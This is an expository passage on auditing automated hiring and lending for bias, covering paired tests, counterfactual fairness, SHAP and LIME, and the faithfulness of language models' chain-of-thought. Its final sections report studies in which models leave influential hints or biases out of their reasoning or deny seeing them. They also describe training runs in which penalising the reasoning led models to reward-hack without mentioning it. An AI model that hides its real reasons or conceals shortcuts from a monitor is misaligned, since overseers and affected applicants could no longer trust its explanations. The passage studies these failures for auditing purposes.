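The result of a paired test can also depend on which answers the auditor allows. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. One version of each résumé was neutral. The others suggested, through community work, activities and interests, that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. All 620 listed English as the only language, because the Singapore résumé study had identified languages as the main clue to ethnicity.

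Chen and Xiao tested nine models whose weights are public, which recovered the intended background in 75.7% of cases overall. They always succeeded with the most explicit clues, but their success rates with the faintest ones ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%.

The researchers then paired résumés with copies that lacked the added passage and asked the models to pick the better candidate, showing each pair in both orders. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. They also tended to prefer a résumé with an added passage, even when the passage was neutral. In a comparison with Anglo candidates, the forced choices produced an impact ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold.

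When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models chose a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disparity disappeared. They also had the models score each résumé separately for the job, and any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. Most models shortlisted every candidate, so the shortlisting decisions gave little evidence for or against a disparity.

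Chen and Xiao conclude that the 0.39 ratio was an artefact of the test. Forced choice can exaggerate a small preference. If a model always rated one group's résumés at 80.1 and another's at 80.0, it would pick the first group every time, and the impact ratio would be zero. But an employer that uses a model to rank applicants also forces it to choose between nearly equal ones, so tiny preferences could decide who gets an interview. An auditor should therefore test the model with the same response options the employer uses.

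Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave nine models pairs of résumés with equal qualifications but different wording and demographic signals. The models could abstain by declaring a tie but did not reliably do so, and in occupations such as software engineering some favoured Black and female candidates.

Castleman and colleagues also included pairs in which one candidate was clearly better qualified, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate in 96% of them. This control matters because a model that ignored résumés altogether could pass a name-change test and still be useless for hiring.

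### When identical applications get different scores

Random variation can look like bias in a paired test if the same application does not always get the same score. In *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International describes testing two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Its staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and submitted the same CV to each. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. For a CV that ChatGPT had written for a technical job, Manatal gave scores of 55% and 78%.

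Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes later tests in which the group told Talenteria to reject candidates who scored below 6 and to send those who scored from 6 to 9 to interview. Under that rule, the legal officer's CV could have led to either result. However, the platform applied the rule inconsistently and left some candidates unsorted.

Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that AI evaluation "may involve some variability" and pointed out that human reviewers may also judge the same CV differently. It told Privacy International that it had since updated its models and scoring. Manatal did not respond.

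Suppose a platform's repeated scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a single pair would differ by at least one point about one time in six, even if the platform ignored the applicant's name. Averaging the differences across 200 independent pairs would reduce the margin of error to about 0.1 points.

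An auditor can measure this variation by submitting identical applications as well as altered ones, as Keita and colleagues did in a small side experiment. Gao and colleagues reduced it by setting the models' temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. An outside auditor of a commercial platform may not be able to change that setting.

### Flagging individual decisions

Most paired tests use invented applicants, but an auditor can also alter a real person's record to check a particular decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes how to do this. The auditor lists the inputs that should not affect the decision, sets them to the values of an advantaged group and runs the model again. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it for human review.

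Barach tested the method on a model trained on census data, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for success in a job application. The model's inputs included sex, race and whether the applicant was over 40. It gave one applicant a score of 28.1 and rejected her, but when the auditor changed those inputs, her score rose to 66.3, enough to advance. The method flagged 8% of all decisions.

An audit method is sound if everything it flags is a real case, and complete if it flags every real case. Barach's flags are sound in a narrow sense, because each one comes with an altered record that produced a different decision from the same model. This assumes the model gives repeatable answers. On a platform as variable as Talenteria, an unchanged CV could score above the cutoff on one run and below it on the next, which would produce a false flag.

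The method cannot detect the influence of a proxy that the auditor did not list. If an auditor listed only group membership, the method would flag none of the invented blind lender's decisions, despite the extra $1.80 for renters. In Barach's census test, reversing all the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to inputs such as education and working hours, which correlate with the protected attributes. The test cannot determine how much of that disparity is justified.

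Barach also reports that the size of the score change identified altered decisions with an AUC of 0.963. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the same recalculation determined which decisions counted as altered.

### Changing what the attribute causes

A paired test holds a person's other characteristics fixed, including any that the protected attribute influenced. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed changing those too. A decision is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group and had everything that follows from membership changed accordingly. Formally, for every possible output y and every alternative group a′:

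P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the model's output, A is the protected attribute and X is the person's other recorded characteristics. Both sides describe the same person, whose actual group is a and actual characteristics are x.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In an invented numerical version, a driver's liking for red cars is x = u + a, where u is aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot observe, and a is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. For a member of the group with x = 3, the calculation has three steps:

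1. Infer the hidden characteristic from the record: u = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change the attribute: a = 0.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it: x = 2 + 0 = 2.

Suppose a blind insurer charges $100 × x, while an aware insurer charges $100 × (x − a):

| Insurer | Actual driver (a = 1, x = 3) | Only a changes (a = 0, x = 3) | a and its effects change (a = 0, x = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | $300 | $300 | $200 |
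| Aware | $200 | $300 | $200 |

If the auditor changes only the race field, the blind insurer passes and the aware insurer fails. Counterfactual fairness gives the opposite verdicts. The aware insurer passes because it uses race to cancel race's effect on car choice, which leaves a price based only on aggressiveness.

Kusner and colleagues applied the idea to 21,790 American law students. They assumed that students' test scores and grades depended on race, sex and a hidden quantity, knowledge. They then predicted first-year grades from estimated knowledge alone. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a blind model, which left out race and sex, and 0.873 for a model that included them. When they simulated the same students with a different race, the blind model's predictions changed.

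### Why data cannot confirm the causal model

The insurance calculation works only if x equals u + a. Other causal models can fit the same data but imply a different answer for each person. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a characteristic (x = 1) and half don't (x = 0). A hidden coin toss, u, might set x = u for everyone, or it might set x = u in one group and x = 1 − u in the other.

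Both models predict the same 50% rate in each group, even if an experimenter could assign people to groups at random. If the coin works the same way for everyone, changing a person's group does not change x, so a decision based on x is counterfactually fair. In the other model, changing the group reverses x for every person, so the decision is unfair to all of them.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable. They recommend treating a causal model as provisional, and developed a way to make predictions approximately fair under several competing models at once. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes that anyone who applies the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider.

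Part of the choice is moral. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and within departments the rates were roughly equal. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a variable such as department choice a "resolving variable" if people accept its influence as non-discriminatory. They prove that, even after people have decided which variables are resolving, no measure based only on the observed data can always determine whether a model discriminates.

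Researchers also disagree about whether counterfactual fairness requires anything beyond equal selection rates. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that a counterfactually fair model also selects groups at equal rates, and that a model with equal rates needs only a trivial modification to be counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. The coin example supports part of that objection, because a decision based on x selects half of each group under both causal models but is counterfactually fair under only one.

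### Whether race can be switched

Courts have reasoned similarly about individual cases. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which Phenomenal World (2019) quotes, the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that this is the wrong model of discrimination. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action. Measuring the effect of race is therefore not enough to identify discrimination. That requires an account of the social practices that make up a racial category and a moral theory of how people in that category should be treated.

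*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a related argument about causal models. These models assume modularity, which means that one causal link can be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to separating being Catholic from attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection. Those practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of a separate trait. If all Catholics attended a Saturday service at a temple instead of Mass, the word "Catholic" would mean something different.

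They argue that sex works in a similar way. The expectation that men rather than women will study mathematics is part of what sex means in society. Holding department choice fixed at Berkeley therefore does not isolate the effect of sex, because there is no separate effect to isolate.

Kusner and colleagues had already answered a simpler version of this objection. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Randomising names on job applications changes one of them, the employer's perception of race. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly distinguish race itself from proxies such as names, which an experimenter can change.

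Tests of how perceived race affects decisions are also disputed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, accept that such tests are possible but argue that they rest on sociological and moral assumptions. Someone has to decide what a decision-maker perceives when they perceive race, and therefore which details an experimenter should change.

Gao and colleagues did change the names in their test, so the objection does not cast doubt on how GPT-3.5-turbo responded to them. It matters more when a test finds no difference. Suppose a hiring model rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and an auditor changes the names on résumés but leaves the colleges alone. The decisions will stay the same, and an auditor who regards the college as an ordinary qualification will pass the model. Someone who sees attending such a college as part of what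 it means to be Black in America would object that the auditor left unchanged what the model penalises.

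## Explaining a decision by scoring its inputs

In a paired test, the auditor chooses which detail to change and can miss the one that matters. Feature attribution instead scores every input by how much it raised or lowered the model's output in a particular case. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods, can both work with black-box access.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

SHAP scores inputs using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one applicant and a baseline, such as its average output.

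Suppose a lender charges $1 on every $100 it lends, plus $2 for renting, $1 for a missed payment and a further $2 for both together. An applicant who rents and has missed a payment pays $6, which is $5 more than a homeowner with no missed payments. To divide the $5, SHAP starts from the homeowner's record and switches in the applicant's details one at a time. The effect of each detail depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every order:

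| Order | Change due to renting | Change due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Renting first | +$2 (from $1 to $3) | +$3 (from $3 to $6) |
| Missed payment first | +$4 (from $2 to $6) | +$1 (from $1 to $2) |
| Average | +$3 | +$2 |

The general formula for the score of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. There are n inputs, of which |S| are in the set, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

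The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline were a renter who had never missed a payment, renting would score $0 and the missed payment would score $3. SHAP usually fills in the other inputs from many people's records and averages the results.

LIME makes many altered copies of an applicant's record and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, write this weight as exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. The formula's coefficients become the scores. If a lender's charge falls steeply with income up to $40,000 and then levels off, LIME will give income a large score for an applicant earning $30,000 and a score near zero for one earning $90,000.

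### Why a low score for a proxy proves little

Suppose an auditor suspects that an input, x₂, is a proxy for race, but another input, x₁, happens to have the same value as x₂ for every applicant. Three models that make identical predictions for all of them would receive different SHAP scores:

| Model | Share of credit for x₁ | Share of credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 100% | 0% |
| f = x₂ | 0% | 100% |
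| f = (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who looked only at the score for x₂ would clear the first model and flag the second, although each racial group gets the same treatment from both. The scores are correct because the first model ignores x₂, but it uses the same information through x₁.

A variant called conditional SHAP fills in missing inputs only from people who match the applicant on the known ones. Anyone with the applicant's x₁ also has the same x₂, so each input gets half the credit in all three models. The suspected proxy no longer gets zero credit, but an input that the model ignores now gets credit too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree in general only when the inputs are independent. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to ask which inputs the formula uses or what information the inputs carry.

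A proxy made up of many inputs can also escape notice. If a model uses ten purchases that together reveal a customer's sex, each purchase may get a small score.

### When retraining changes the ranking

Exact duplicates are rare, but strongly correlated inputs are common. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can have all three of these properties:

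- Faithful: it matches the scores in each trained model.
- Stable: it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- Complete: it puts every pair of inputs in order.

The main assumption is that training can produce models that differ in which of two correlated inputs they rely on more. If one model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income, any fixed ranking of these inputs must be wrong for one of the models.

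Caraker and colleagues consider an audit that scores a model's inputs to look for a proxy for a protected attribute. They assume that the proxy is correlated with an input that is not a proxy, that the two are about equally important, and that training favours neither. Under these assumptions, an audit of a single model flags the proxy about half the time, and audits of two separately trained models disagree half the time. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable importance rankings in 68% of them.

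However, the randomness arises during training. An auditor who examines the same deployed model twice should get almost the same scores, and these may describe that model correctly. The theorem is a reason not to generalise from one model to every model the lender might train.

How often rankings flip in practice is also unclear. In a credit example, Caraker and colleagues found that retraining changed 28% of the reasons for refusing applicants when two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, but none at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7. Their experiments conflict on how much more important one input must be before the ranking is stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effect of 0.2, the order flipped 48% of the time in one experiment and never in another.

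Their remedy is to train at least 25 models with different random seeds and average the sizes of each input's SHAP scores across the models. Interchangeable inputs then get similar averages, so the auditor reports a tie. They found this reduced flips to below 1%.

The averages describe the models that the lender's training process tends to produce, and the model that decided a particular application may differ from them. If the lender deployed f = x₁, an average over many models could still give half the credit to x₂. An outside auditor would also need the training data and code to produce the other models.

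### What a score says about changing an input

Applicants often want to know what would happen if one of their details changed, and they may not be able to learn this from a SHAP score. Suppose a model uses only income and gives applicants an average approval score of 50. Someone who earns $40,000 gets 60, so SHAP gives their income a score of +10. A pay rise to $45,000 could raise their approval score to 65 in one such model and lower it to 55 in another, but the SHAP score for their current income would be +10 in both.

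*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that have two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. Second, if the model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

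The theorem also assumes that the model can behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can. Under its assumptions, a test that uses the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output is not guaranteed a true positive rate above its false positive rate, so it may do no better than guessing.

This result covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one of credit applications. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only small changes to the inputs sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

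Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then testing the model directly. In one calculation, about 20,000 queries were enough to detect sensitivity to any of ten inputs more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's output could not change too abruptly. A paired test is a simple version of this approach.

Later papers have mostly tried to build better methods and have not overturned the theorem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring inputs separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that the properties researchers usually demand of attribution methods are too restrictive. It starts with scores for very simple functions and combines them to explain more complex models.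 With either approach, auditors still need to check whether a score answers their question.

### When explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen these methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy in favour of the refusal and another counted it against.

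Krishna and colleagues compared six methods of scoring inputs on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on German credit records, which had 20 inputs, than on criminal justice records, which had seven. In a separate survey, 86% of responses came from people who either resolved such disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

Even two ways of estimating Shapley values can give different scores to a protected attribute. In a case study of credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) reports that LIME and one version of SHAP gave positive scores to the youngest age groups and negative scores to several older ones. Another version of SHAP also gave the youngest groups positive scores, but its scores for the other groups were much closer to neutral. An auditor could therefore reach different conclusions about age depending on the software.

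Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications to predict default. The methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but ordered them differently. LIME's top input, owning a home, came 11th under SHAP. Sampling may account for some of this difference, since the researchers ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50.

The way an organisation records an input can also change the scores. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped people's ages into bands while keeping the classifier fixed. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but for between 45% and 94%, SHAP scores changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. The overall ranking of inputs hardly changed, so an explanation of one person's decision may be much less stable than a summary of the whole model.

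LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME estimates the effect of small changes near the applicant, while SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline. In the income example, SHAP gives the same positive score in both models, while LIME would give a positive score in the first and a negative score in the second. Sarpong and Commey therefore think it is usually a mistake to ask which explanation is correct, and they want researchers to report the assumptions behind each one.

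### Explaining a gap between groups

SHAP and LIME score only the inputs they receive, so an explanation of a model that isn't given race contains no score for race. The missing score confirms that race is not an input, but it provides no evidence about whether other inputs act as proxies for race.

Even when a model uses the protected attribute as an input, a low score for that attribute does not show that the model is fair. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, trained a model to predict high incomes from census data, then retrained it with a penalty for relying on sex. The score for sex fell to zero, but more than 98% of predictions stayed the same. The gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the scores for marital status and relationship rose.

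Begley and colleagues propose using SHAP scores to explain the gap in a model's average output between two groups. In effect, the auditor averages each input's scores within each group and subtracts one group's average from the other's. These differences add up to the gap. The auditor needs to know each person's group, but it doesn't have to be an input to the model.

This can expose a joint proxy, such as the inputs u and v, which reveal the protected attribute only in combination. u and v differ for 90% of people with a = 1 and for 10% of people with a = 0. Suppose a model adds $1 to the charge when they differ. Half of all people pay it, so someone whose inputs differ pays $0.50 more than average, and SHAP assigns $0.25 to each input. When the inputs match, SHAP assigns −$0.25 to each. The average score for u is therefore +$0.20 among people with a = 1 and −$0.20 among the rest, a difference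 of $0.40. The difference for v is also $0.40, so together the two inputs account for the whole $0.80 gap in average charges.

The sign of an input's score for each group can help an organisation choose a remedy. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) describes a case in which income raises acceptance rates for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing the role of income would narrow the gap by lowering both rates, with men's falling further. If marital status raises men's acceptance rate and lowers women's, reducing its role would lower men's rate and raise women's.

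The scores do not show how much of a gap is justified. In the invented lender's blind model, they attribute the whole gap to renting, although nearly half of it is the effect of the deleted attribute, which the model now picks up through renting.

Comparing scores before and after deletion can reveal that shift. Relative to the average borrower, renting adds $1.00 to a renter's charge in the aware model and $1.90 in the blind one. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) uses SHAP to make this kind of comparison and proposes models that omit race while keeping the other inputs' influence close to what it was before.

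Checking each input's scores separately can also falsely reassure an auditor. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that equal scores are neither sufficient nor necessary for equal treatment of groups. Suppose a lender adds up two inputs, each 0 or 1, and approves only applicants with a total of 2. The inputs always match in group A and always differ in group B, but each equals 1 for half the people in both groups. The scores for each input are distributed identically in the two groups, and the average total is 1 in both. Yet the lender approves half of group A and nobody in group B. To find the disparity, the auditor would have to score each input's contribution to the approval instead of to the total.

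Dividing a gap among inputs also ignores how the inputs affect one another, as *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out. If sex affects working hours, and hours affect income, a score for income does not show where the gap began.

### Reasons that are true but incomplete

Lenders may have to give reasons even when their models are hard to explain. According to Caraker and colleagues, Regulation B requires American lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. They warn that a lender could cite low income after one training run and a high debt-to-income ratio after another. They recommend giving both as joint reasons when the scores don't reliably separate them.

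Even a stable reason can leave out a factor that influenced the decision. Pratama and Tseng studied a model that used a loan grade from A to G, which already reflected the applicant's credit history. A previous default therefore ranked only 16th of 17 inputs under SHAP, although it influenced the decision through the grade. They conclude that a notice omitting the default "may be accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision."

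A short list also leaves out smaller contributions. In the same study, each applicant's four highest-ranked inputs accounted for an average of 72% of the total size of the scores.

Even a complete explanation of a decision may not show that an input is a proxy. The hypothetical lender could truthfully tell renters that they pay more because they rent, without revealing that renting is partly a proxy for group membership.

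These examples assume that the lender is honest. Pratama and Tseng note that someone can also deliberately make SHAP and LIME explanations misleading.

### Using a model that people can read

Pratama and Tseng recount the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that, because of such failures, organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. With a simple scorecard, the formula that makes the decision also explains it, so nobody has to rely on a separate method that might describe the model incorrectly.

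An interpretable model may be less accurate. On Pratama and Tseng's data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.954 for a combination of five more complex models. At the cutoffs they chose, logistic regression flagged 570 of 5,095 good borrowers as likely defaulters, while the combination flagged 40 and caught more of the actual defaulters.

That is a serious disadvantage for applicants, but the evidence comes from one dataset and one interpretable model. A small decision tree or a scorecard with a few well-chosen combinations of inputs might have done better. In Höltgen and Oliver's Swiss employment data, logistic regression ranked people nearly as well as boosted trees. A lender that claims to need an opaque model should therefore compare it with good interpretable ones on its own data.

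Interpretability does not guarantee fairness. The simple model in Alcarva's study fell short of the four-fifths rule. Readable formulas can also hide the choice between correlated inputs. Lasso, a method that shortens formulas by setting many weights to zero, may keep one of two near-duplicate inputs and drop the other. If the dropped input is a suspected proxy, a reader might not realise that the remaining one carries nearly the same information.

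But proxies are easier to find and dispute in a formula that people can read. In the invented lender's blind model, a borrower can see the extra charge for renting and ask the lender to justify it. If renting were one of a thousand interacting inputs, the borrower would first have to discover that it mattered.

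## What a language model says about its own reasons

A language model can explain a decision in ordinary sentences, which most people find easier to follow than a list of SHAP scores. Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

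Because the model's reasoning comes before its answer, auditors may read it as an explanation of its decision, as researchers often do. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 38%.

### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what influenced the answer. A plausible explanation can fail this test. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. They then swapped the candidates' genders, left everything else the same and asked again:

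| | Original question | Genders swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the 54-year-old | 26% (a man) | 70% (a woman) |
| Chose the 26-year-old | 74% (a woman) | 30% (a man) |
| Explanations that cited traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that cited age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that cited gender | 0% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 usually chose the woman. One explanation for choosing the younger woman was her problem-solving skills, and one for choosing the older woman was her experience. Either explanation would sound reasonable to someone who had not seen the other version of the question.

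Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a faithfulness score. For each factor in a question, they measure how much the model's answers shift when the factor changes and how often its explanations imply that the factor mattered. The score is the correlation between these two sets of numbers.

A high score can still hide the omission that matters most to a bias audit. Suppose a lender's language model produced these results:

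| Factor | Effect on the answers | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.9 | 90% |
| Debts | 0.6 | 60% |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 50% |
| Race | 0.1 | 0% |
| Hobbies | 0 | 0% |

The correlation is above 0.99, even though race affects the answers and no explanation mentions it. Matton and colleagues argue that knowing which factors the explanations misrepresent is at least as important as knowing the overall score.

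### Adding a hint and reading the reasoning

The standard test of faithfulness adds a step to a paired test. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with an extra detail that should not affect the answer, such as a hint that an expert favours option C. If the answer changes to match the hint, the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they gave the models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models tended to choose A for new questions and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern. As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the experiment shows that a question can affect the answer without going through the written reasoning.

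Turpin and colleagues also tested for social bias, using questions from *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Some of these questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, such as commit a crime, without giving enough information to tell. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about each person, then swapped it between them. A model that relied on the evidence would have changed its answer. The models often kept the answer that fitted a stereotype, and their explanations cited whichever evidence supported it without mentioning the stereotype.

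Reasoning models write much more before answering, but they also often leave out what influenced their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete.

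Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 exam questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. These rates are approximate because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three automated ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

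An auditor's findings also depend on which text the auditor can read. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An auditor who receives only the final answer from a commercial hiring platform could miss evidence that appears only in the reasoning text.

Asking a model for its reasons may not help. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models used a hint in a question to choose their answers but denied seeing any hint.

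### Unmentioned biases in hiring and lending

Hints in exam questions are artificial, and a model might treat an applicant's race differently. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for biases that models act on but do not mention when they screen job applicants, approve loans or admit students. They automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests details that might affect decisions.
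2. For each detail, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the detail and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under audit decides on both versions and writes its reasoning.
4. McNemar's test checks whether the detail shifts decisions in one direction, after a correction for the number of details tested.
5. Another model reads the reasoning for the pairs with different decisions and checks whether it cites the detail as a reason.

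Arcuschin and colleagues call a detail an "unverbalized bias" if its effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of those pairs. They found such biases in all seven models they tested:

| Task | Applicants favoured without mention | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 |
| Hiring | People with Black-sounding names | 5 |
| Loans | Women | 5 |
| Loans | People with better English | 3 |
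| Loans | People who wrote formally | 2 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 |

The effects were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. In one loan experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decisions differed. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem when it rejected one version, but as outweighed by good credit when it approved the other.

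An auditor who read only the rejection would find a normal financial reason. The ratio was real and may have influenced the decision, but the explanation was misleading because it left out the detail that made the same ratio acceptable for someone else.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and either to state this in its reasoning or to keep it secret. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and never flagged an openly stated one as secret. But it can find only biases that the first language model suggests. It also doesn't recognise when the reasoning cites a proxy, such as a hobby more common among women, instead of the attribute itself.

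Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, and leave it to others to judge whether, for example, it is acceptable for a lender to favour formal writing. The hiring applications were all for one software engineering job, so the preference for women may not hold in other occupations.

Writing out reasons might still make a model's decisions fairer. Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller effects than Karvonen and Marks did in an earlier study of the same résumés. Karvonen and Marks had reported that written reasoning reduces bias, but Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation can increase it.

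### Penalising what the reasoning mentions

A developer might try to solve the problem by training a model to write reasoning that sounds unbiased. Google has reported accidentally applying this kind of pressure in a small training run that was not part of any released model, when it applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

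Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. But features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

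Dragan and Popa (2026) use this example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI reported a similar problem in *CoT Monitoring* in March 2025. Light training against a monitor that read the reasoning improved the behaviour of OpenAI's models, but heavier training taught them to cheat without revealing their intentions.

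Neither company was testing for racial or gender bias, but the same incentive would exist in a lending model. Suppose a lender trains a language model to reproduce its past decisions, some of which were racially biased. The model earns one point for each decision it matches and loses half a point each time its reasoning mentions race. It matches 80% of the decisions without using race, and 82% when it infers race from names and uses it.

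| What the model does | Points for matching | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race and always mentions it | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Ignores race | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Uses race and never mentions it | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |

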